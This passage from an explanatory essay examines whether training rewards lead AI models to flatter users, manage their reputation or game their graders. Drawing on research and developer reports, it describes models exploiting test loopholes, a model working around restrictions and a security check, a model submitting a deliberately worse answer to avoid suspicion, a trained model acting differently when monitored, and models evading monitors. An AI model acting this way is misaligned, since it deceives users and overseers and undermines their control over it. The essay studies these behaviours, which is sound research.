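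An adviser could do something similar over several sessions. If training rewards the sum of the founder's ratings, the adviser benefits from lowering the founder's standards in the first session so that the second is rated higher. MONA removes this incentive because later ratings don't count toward the reward for an earlier session.

But MONA can't stop flattery that works within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the founder is the overseer, flattery still scores 1.0 and candour 0.4. The adviser also has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval now. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual replies.

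An expert overseer could mark down the claim that the founder is a gifted salesperson because the adviser had no evidence for it, a fault that hindsight wouldn't reveal. But the same overseer may miss a subtle error that would have shown up in the accounts within months. Hindsight is therefore more useful for assessing advice with measurable results, while an overseer's judgement is more useful for praise and opinions that no later event will test.

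MONA also prevents a system from learning excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance, such as the famous 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend using MONA on the models of early 2025, both because of this limitation and because those models could still be monitored.

### Rewards for whole conversations and for coming back

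A reward can cover a whole conversation without depending on whether the user liked it. In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) train a model to choose between three actions before it replies: ask for clarification, go along with the user, or contradict the user. The model can ask several questions before choosing one of the other two actions. A simulated user sometimes pushes a belief. The reward for the entire exchange adds points for a correct answer and subtracts points for each question, for contradicting a user who isn't pushing a belief, and for adopting a belief that the user pushes.

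Suppose a model gets 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.2 for asking a question, 0.3 for contradicting the user needlessly, and 1 for adopting the belief the user is pushing. If a simulated founder insists that a subscriber is worth more than £60, a model that agrees gets −1, while one that corrects the calculation gets 1, or 0.8 if it asks a question first. If the founder only asked a neutral question, a model that contradicts them gets only 0.7 for a correct answer, so the reward also discourages disagreement for show.

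The researchers train the model under many settings of these weights, then train a second component to choose suitable weights based on the user's message. They report less sycophancy without a loss of accuracy across three models and 11 languages.

The reward formula doesn't include the user's approval, so the model gains nothing by managing the user's opinion over several turns. But someone must already know the right answer and which belief the user is pushing. That works for the coffee sums. When a question has no known answer and no marked belief, both main terms drop out, and the reward doesn't measure whether the founder's talent deserves praise.

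Companies can more easily collect data on whether people come back. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It didn't say how long the term was, how it would measure satisfaction, or whether the measure would serve as a training reward or only as a check. In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and personality, adding an optional early testing phase, and giving more weight to hands-on testing, but its list of changes didn't mention long-term satisfaction. The same account says that A/B tests before a release look at usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

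OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The post is not evidence that OpenAI also used return visits as a reward in training.

Rewarding a model for return visits would risk encouraging flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more inclined to come back. A founder might leave an adviser whose praise cost them their savings, but someone who was told they were right in a family quarrel might return for years. Useful help could also go unrewarded, since a founder whose problem was solved might have no reason to come back.

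### The case for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. They accept that immediate preferences work well when a user can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. They worry about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things.

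They propose that developers measure delayed results, such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals, and follow people through a series of conversations. Single-session tests miss harm that builds up through small nudges. As examples, they cite press reports of users who withdrew from friends and lost sleep over weeks as a chatbot kept affirming their beliefs.

Users' long-term well-being is a different target from their long-term approval. In the opening example, the selective flatterer gets the best ratings, but a candid adviser might score higher on a measure of whether the founder had become better at selling. The difference is smaller if developers measure well-being with questionnaires, because a founder who wrongly believes that the adviser has helped will report progress and little regret.

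Anderson and colleagues also describe a practical obstacle called the credit-assignment problem. When a result arrives after many conversations, it's hard to tell which of them caused it, and training tends to go back to relying on whatever signal is plentiful. Suppose users give a rating at the end of the year, and it varies with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons unrelated to the adviser. If one candid conversation raises the rating by 0.4 points, a comparison needs about 50 users per group for the effect to equal two standard errors. If it raises the rating by only 0.05 points, the comparison needs about 3,200 per group. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on individual replies arrive within minutes and are much more closely connected to the reply.

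Anderson and colleagues want the mode to be optional so that the assistant doesn't impose its own idea of a good life. Users would choose whether it acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The assistant would have to justify its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, so a candid assistant that is too heavy-handed might drive away the people it was meant to help.

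### Satisfying users by changing them

The main objection to longer-run feedback is that it rewards changing the user. Imagine a fourth adviser who spends much of the first session persuading the founder that accountants don't understand subscription businesses. The founder finds this slightly tedious and rates the session 0.9. After that, the founder no longer trusts the accounts and rates the next two sessions 1.0 each, for a total of 2.9, the highest of any adviser. This adviser would have lost to plain flattery if only the first session's rating counted, so the manipulation is worthwhile only over the longer horizon.

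*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early formal account of this danger. A news service scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions. It can also make its readers more predictable, by changing what they like or driving away those who are hard to predict. Other researchers had already studied such effects, but Krueger and colleagues believed they were the first to examine incentives that affect a system's behavior under one training method but not under another.

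Losing difficult users also raises average satisfaction. If half of an adviser's users rate it 0.9 and the other half, who dislike flattery, rate it 0.4, the average is 0.65. If the second half leave, the average rises to 0.9 without any improvement in the advice.

Krueger and colleagues built a small simulation of a news service in which seeing an article always made a reader more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. They trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others with an added outer round of selection, in which 20 copies learned side by side and copies of the strongest regularly replaced the weakest fifth. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and shifted the audience more quickly towards a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders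 that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their audience.

The researchers built the possibility of changing readers into the simulation, so it can't show how easily a real service changes people. The effect of selection is more informative. In the simpler game from Carlsmith's discussion, policy-gradient agents took the immediate point. When the researchers added the same kind of selection, many learned to give up reward now for reward later. A chatbot company might lengthen its models' horizon in this way without intending to. If it trains each version on single replies but keeps the versions whose users are happiest or most active a month later, it selects for any effect a version has on its users during that month.

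Changing people isn't always bad. A candid warning about the coffee sums should change the founder's beliefs. Krueger and colleagues therefore prefer to remove a system's incentive to change people rather than reward it for keeping them as they are. Such a reward would penalise good arguments along with manipulation.

They tried to remove the incentive to change users by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would get any benefit. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation. It would probably be even harder with chatbots, because if one model advises every founder, a founder whose standards it has lowered will get the same model as their next adviser, and that model will still benefit from the change.

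## Does training on long agentic tasks make models manage their reputation?

Agentic training usually rewards the result of a long task, not the user's opinion. The coffee founder might ask an agent to rebuild the company's accounts overnight. In the morning, a program would check that the totals balance and give the same score whether or not the founder liked the agent.

Training on long agentic tasks doesn't directly give a model a reason to flatter anyone or protect its reputation, but it might do so indirectly. Planning skills learned from working on accounts could carry over to dealing with people, the model could learn to please whatever grades it, its goals could persist after the task ends, or a stored memory could give it a continuing relationship to protect. There is good evidence that models can learn to please a grader, but much less evidence for the other three possibilities.

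### How a long task assigns credit

In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose the agent does the accounts eight times. Three attempts pass the check and earn 1, and five fail and earn 0, so the average is 0.375. Training makes every action in the passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and every action in the failing ones less likely, with a weight of 0.375. In a passing attempt, opening the right bank statement in the first minute gets as much credit as the final correction six hours later.

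Training on long agentic tasks extends the horizon from one reply to one task. But the horizon ends when the program checks the totals, so the founder's opinion next month doesn't affect the reward.

Everything else in a passing attempt gets credit too. Suppose the March bank statement is missing. Attempts that invent a figure pass, while attempts that report the gap fail because they leave a total blank. Inventing the figure then gets the same weight of 0.625 as honest bookkeeping. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a similar test, in which one of several task files is empty and the scoring program accepts any answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. The summary was deceptive, but it didn't flatter anyone, and nobody's esteem depended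 on it.

Approval still plays some part in training. Some of the models in that study were also trained against reward models on a broader set of tasks, and commercial chatbots usually go through preference training. If a finished model manages its reputation, agentic training may not be the cause.

### Does skill at planning carry over to people?

A model that can carry out a plan over six hours of bookkeeping has much of what it needs to do so over six meetings with a founder. It can track what it has already done, predict which faults a check will find, and accept an early setback for a better result later. If it had also picked up some concern for people's good opinion, through imitation or preference training, better planning would let it act on that concern with more foresight.

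But skill at planning doesn't give a model the goal of managing its reputation. A chess program plans better than any person at chess, and it isn't built to influence what its opponent thinks of it.

Researchers could test this by comparing a model's candour at a last meeting with its candour at the first of many, both before and after agentic training. If the model now uses its planning skill to gain esteem, the difference between the two meetings should be larger after training. If training has only made the model better at keeping track of details, the later version will spot more faults in the coffee plan but report them equally at both meetings.

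Nobody has published that comparison, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what a model designed to work alone for very long periods did in limited internal use. Its instructions were to post some results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour getting past the restrictions and then submitted the results publicly.

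In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and told the user in its comments that it was doing so. An agent guarding its reputation would have had good reason to keep quiet about this or not do it. The model's openness suggests that it was pursuing the task and paying little attention to what the user would think.

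OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model within its limits for longer. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have come from models forgetting their instructions. OpenAI gives examples without saying how often the misbehaviour happened, so they can't show a trend.

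### Playing to the grader

On any task, a model scores well by producing what the grader rewards. This strategy, called reward-seeking, works almost everywhere in training, so a model that learned it might keep using it even when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Ajeya Cotra described the idea before there was evidence for it, contrasting "sycophants", which seek their evaluators' approval, with "schemers", which have plans of their own.

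Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding problems. They tested both models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers and users wouldn't want. The second model did so more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

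Some of this is a gain in ability, because earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. Misunderstanding may also contribute. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told a range of commercial models not to use the specific exploit, cheating nearly vanished in a sales-quota setting but persisted more in some coding settings.

Two of the settings come close to reputation management. In one, the model is a customer service agent instructed to end each conversation with a link where customers can rate it. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In the other, the model sorts a user's email and finds a colleague's message recommending a better email assistant. The researchers measure how much more often it hides this message than a similar one about a replacement for a different tool.

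Averaged over the model pairs, exploitation rose after training in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of these two. That is suggestive, but the scores in both settings could have other explanations. A model might skip the link because asking an angry person for a rating seems tactless. The researchers also count negative differences as zero, so a model that treats both groups alike will score slightly above zero by chance. Neither setting varies whether the customer or user will come back.

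### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believes. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

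The experiment uses thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what different parties prefer. One copy of a model trains on documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. Another copy trains on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader rewards, the model puts the grader ahead of users.

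The documents have to give two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties probably shared it. A model that wrote single quotation marks might therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader had more influence on the latest version than on the earliest in all three contests. In contests without the grader, preferences changed comparatively little.

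They then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

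| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplies them by about 68 in the late version. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

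This is strong evidence that the model cares about its score, but weak evidence that it cares about esteem. The supervisor would feel betrayed, and the documents also described the leadership's view of lying, yet the late version mostly acted in ways that would lose the good opinion of both. It was also honest 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model can therefore behave well in a test without taking pride in honesty, planning to win anyone's regard or having any particular interest in the person it is talking to.

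The result depends on the documents changing only the beliefs they describe. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known party, and tried to identify that party. The method correctly identified the grader and the leadership. For the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations, perhaps because that training hadn't fully worked. They also tested two models that another group had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. On one coding-style choice, the grader's advantage rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

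A more basic objection is that a model can earn high scores through habit, without any notion of a grader. A model that always skips difficult tests may be repeating a trick that once worked. Habit is a poor explanation for the late o3 results, because the model's behaviour changed when only its information about the grader changed. But those results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge are quite different from long, complex projects. There is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking than that longer tasks do.

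### Pleasing the grader for its own sake, or for later?

A reward-seeker may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something later, such as remaining in use. Only the second kind manages its reputation. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same team, proposes that current reward-seeking is probably of the first kind, though the team concedes that all its experiments are consistent with both kinds.

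It also proposes telling them apart by changing what the model believes will happen if it pleases the grader. For the founder's bookkeeping agent, documents could teach one copy that reviewers decide which agents the company keeps, and another that reviewers' notes are thrown away, while teaching both the same things about what reviewers like. The two copies should behave alike if the model wants approval for its own sake, but if it wants approval in order to stay in use, only the first should try to impress reviewers.

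### Can a goal outlast the task?

Training on longer tasks might also produce goals with no time limit. Carlsmith's gold-collecting model could earn the same reward whether it wanted coins only during its ten minutes or indefinitely. An agent trained on week-long projects could likewise come to want the company to succeed that week or to succeed in general. If it wanted the company to succeed in general, it would need people to keep using it, which would give it a reason to keep their good opinion after the project ended.

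Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an episode can cover more than one session, since work from several sessions could earn a shared reward. A developer could also grade a task immediately and revise the grade if a fault turns up a month later, which would lengthen the training horizon without slowing training.

There is good reason to doubt that such long-term goals would survive training. To serve one, a model has to reason that scoring well now will help later, but it gets the same reward if it skips that step and simply tries to score well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that this reasoning might fade from disuse, leaving a model that pursues a high score for its own sake.

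Selection might also matter, because developers test models and discard the ones that misbehave. Redwood Research describes several kinds of system that could emerge from training and selection together. The table applies three of them to the coffee founder.

| System | What it wants | Would it openly misbehave for a high score if developers would then withdraw it? | When the founder's opinion matters to it |
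|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A high score on the present task | Yes | When the opinion affects the score |
| Influence-seeker | To be the system that people use | No | When the opinion affects whether people keep using it |
| Schemer | A long-term result, for which it has to stay in use | No | When the opinion affects that result |

The influence-seeker is the closest of these to a reputation manager, because it will give up reward now if that keeps it in service. Redwood Research also mentions a system that wants, above all, for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix, and calls this motivation highly natural. Such a system would guard its reputation with developers, whether or not it did the same with users.

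Testing could make influence-seekers more common among the models that remain. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 50 are well behaved, 45 are reward-seekers and 5 are influence-seekers. A test that tempts models to misbehave catches 90% of the reward-seekers, because they give in, and none of the influence-seekers. Misbehaving models fall from 50% of the candidates to about 16%, but influence-seekers rise from 10% of the misbehaving models to just over half. Repeating the same test won't remove them.

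This argument is about idealised systems, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed. Nobody knows the proportions, and any of them could be zero. Evidence of reputation management would be a model that turns down an easy reward because taking it would damage its prospects, but takes the same reward when it has no prospects to damage.

### A model with a long-term goal

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model already has a long-term goal. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, the aim of helping as many people as possible over time. They used artificial documents and example tasks to teach it to value its own continued operation only as a means of helping more people, to treat rules as facts with reasons and consequences, and to recognise when someone is monitoring it. None of this material showed the model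 behaving well only when watched.

They then trained it by reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a company rule that made it less helpful. In the sales task, for example, the free plan was best for every customer, but the model had instructions to push the paid one. They rewarded the model for the quality of its work and for obeying the rule. The instructions also said that reviewers might look at a session and that breaking the rule could end the deployment. After training, the researchers compared how often the model obeyed the rule when it was monitored and when it wasn't.

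| Task | Company rule | Gap in obedience before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling software | Push the paid plan on everyone | 10 points | 95 points |
| Repairing code | Do minimal work for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Answering questions | Withhold answers on sensitive topics or pass them to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

Training neither rewarded nor discouraged the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour. Suppose obeying the rule earns 1 and breaking it earns 0. Because the researchers monitored every training episode, a model that always obeys and a model that obeys only when watched would both average 1. If a tenth of the episodes had looked unmonitored and still counted towards the reward, the second model would have averaged 0.9 and training would have favoured the first.

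The model's written reasoning fits reputation management. Before this training, 2% to 26% of its obedient replies under monitoring included reasoning about oversight as a means to an end, compared with 92% to 100% afterwards. In an example from before the reinforcement learning, the model weighs the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future customers if the company withdrew the model.

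In the sales task, the model gives the customer good advice unless reviewers are watching, when it gives bad advice. The reviewers prize sales, so a model that cares about its standing with them misleads the customer. Monitoring makes the model less honest here, although it would usually be expected to do the opposite. Concern for reputation pushes a model towards whatever its audience values, and a model that serves a company has more than one audience, in this case the reviewers and the customer.

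Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave the model its long-term goal, so their experiment doesn't show that agentic training creates one. A comparison model without the goal developed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third it developed some gap, but its reasoning was mostly about following the policy. The comparison model also had much less preliminary training, which could account for part of the difference.

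The researchers also chose the versions of the tasks that brought out this reasoning most often. Nobody has checked the automated labels on the reasoning against human judgement. The reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have taught the model to obey everywhere. The result appeared in full in one other open model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models.

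The habit carried over between the three tasks but not to a less similar test, in which the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The model distorted the recommendation 13% of the time before reinforcement learning and between 4.5% and 11% afterwards. When it gave a reason, it usually cited the disruption to the executives it worked for, and rarely its own survival. The training had strengthened a way of dealing with one kind of rule rather than a general desire to stay in favour.

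### Would memory give an agent a reputation to protect?

Unlike an agent that starts afresh on each project, one that keeps notes about the founder can see that it once warned about the cost of winning subscribers and that the founder was later grateful. It also has some evidence that they will meet again. If it had a reason to care about the next project, it could treat each one as an investment in the relationship.

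Notes can also preserve a goal that training never rewarded. Redwood Research suggests that an AI's values might drift as it reflects during use, and that the changes could spread to other copies through stored memories, shared context or continued training. An agent that only wants a high score today has little reason to record that goal in its notes, whereas an agent with a long-term goal does. Even a goal that rarely arises could persist this way. If an agent has a 2% chance in each session of writing itself a note to stay on the founder's good side, and nobody deletes the note, the chance that it has written one within fifty sessions is about 64%.

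Notes can also make an agent more flattering simply by changing its prompt, as in PersistBench, even if the agent has no interest in a continuing relationship. OpenAI found that instructions fade over long runs, which is another reason for caution. A model that loses track of its instructions within one task may not be able to manage its reputation over twelve months.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give an agent identical notes and tell it either that its memory will carry over to the next project or that someone will erase it tonight. If the notes work only by changing the prompt, they should have the same effect in both cases. An agent that is looking after a relationship should take more care over the founder's later opinion of it when it expects the relationship to continue. It should also record different things, such as which of its mistakes the founder has noticed.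 The founder's memory matters too, because an agent might protect its standing with someone who will remember it even if its own memory will be erased.

The experiments on reward-seeking and long-term goals don't test this, because their episodes end with the task.

### What the newest models do

Developers and outside testers have recently caught several leading models tailoring their behaviour to their graders, and Højmark and colleagues collect some of the cases. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. Such cheating raises a score but would damage a reputation if discovered, so this too looks like concern for a score rather than for reputation.

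A case from Anthropic is more ambiguous. One of its Claude Mythos models gained access to the correct answers without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model managing its reputation would do this, but so would a model protecting only its score on this one task. If the inspection could happen only after the score was final, the two would behave differently, because the model protecting only its score would have no reason to disguise anything.

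Models don't always write down their thoughts about graders. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers weakened or altered the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that the representation affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model was seeking any person's good opinion.

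Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that reasoning about graders and oversight increased over the same o3 training run. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. This awareness can make a model look loyal to users. In one transcript, a model concludes that it should side with the user because a grader would reward that. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

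Explicit remarks about being tested are rare in some other experiments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw them at extremely low rates, though they had limited access to most models' reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found almost none in their model before or after reinforcement learning. This makes it unlikely that their model behaved differently under monitoring only because it thought it was in an experiment.

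OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

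Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches half, giving 10 flags. If Astra gets 5 flags, it may misbehave in 10 tasks with the monitor still catching half, or in 20 with the monitor catching only a quarter. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely to violate restrictions overall and that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it was asked to evade. That favours less misbehaviour as the explanation. Neither explanation requires Astra to care about its reputation, since a model can be able to hide something on request without wanting to be well thought of.

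### Do flattery and deception rise together?

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran a standard sycophancy test on Kimi K2.6 at each stage of training, and its score stayed the same throughout. Its score on an honesty test fell when they taught it the long-term goal and fell further after reinforcement learning on the sales task, a change that a developer who tested only for sycophancy would have missed. This suggests that flattery and deception don't both come from a single desire for approval, because training that increased a model's deception would then usually increase its flattery too.

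Older work had suggested a closer link. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied whether models that learn milder ways of gaming their rewards later tamper with the reward itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it among several papers that found rewarding some exploits can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) later trained models on coding tasks with loopholes. The models learned to cheat, and their misbehaviour sometimes extended to pretending to share their developers' values and sabotaging safety research.

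*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues cut this spread by 75–90% with inoculation prompting, a one-line change to the training prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model could still cheat, so the spread seems to depend partly on whether it sees cheating as a violation. This suggests that rewarding the outcome doesn't by itself determine what a model learns about how to treat people.

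Hryszko argues that flattery and coercion come from the same source. Preference training rewards a model for pleasing users, while safety training rewards it for suspecting them, so the user becomes both a source of reward and a threat. On this view, a model flatters in ordinary conditions and turns to blackmail or sabotage when flattery can't remove the threat. In an experiment with four models and 3,000 trials, he changed only how the instructions described the model's relationship with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that produced enough coercive replies to compare, and its rate fell from 41.5% to 19.0%.

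That supports the idea that a model's picture of its relationship with people affects its behaviour under threat. It doesn't show that this behaviour and flattery have a common source. That would require evidence that the same change in instructions, or the same internal representation, also controls how much the model flatters. In the Kimi result, honesty fell but sycophancy didn't change, which is evidence against a single source, at least in a model whose deception served a company rule.

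Comparisons between commercial models are rougher, because the tests differ as well as the models. Flattery fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on one set of tests, and Anthropic reported less of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. However, METR detected more cheating in the later GPT-5.6 Sol than in any model it had tested before. OpenAI then reported better behaviour from GPT-6 Astra. These results can't establish a trend in either direction, but they do show that a developer can reduce flattery in one generation and still find serious cheating in a later one.
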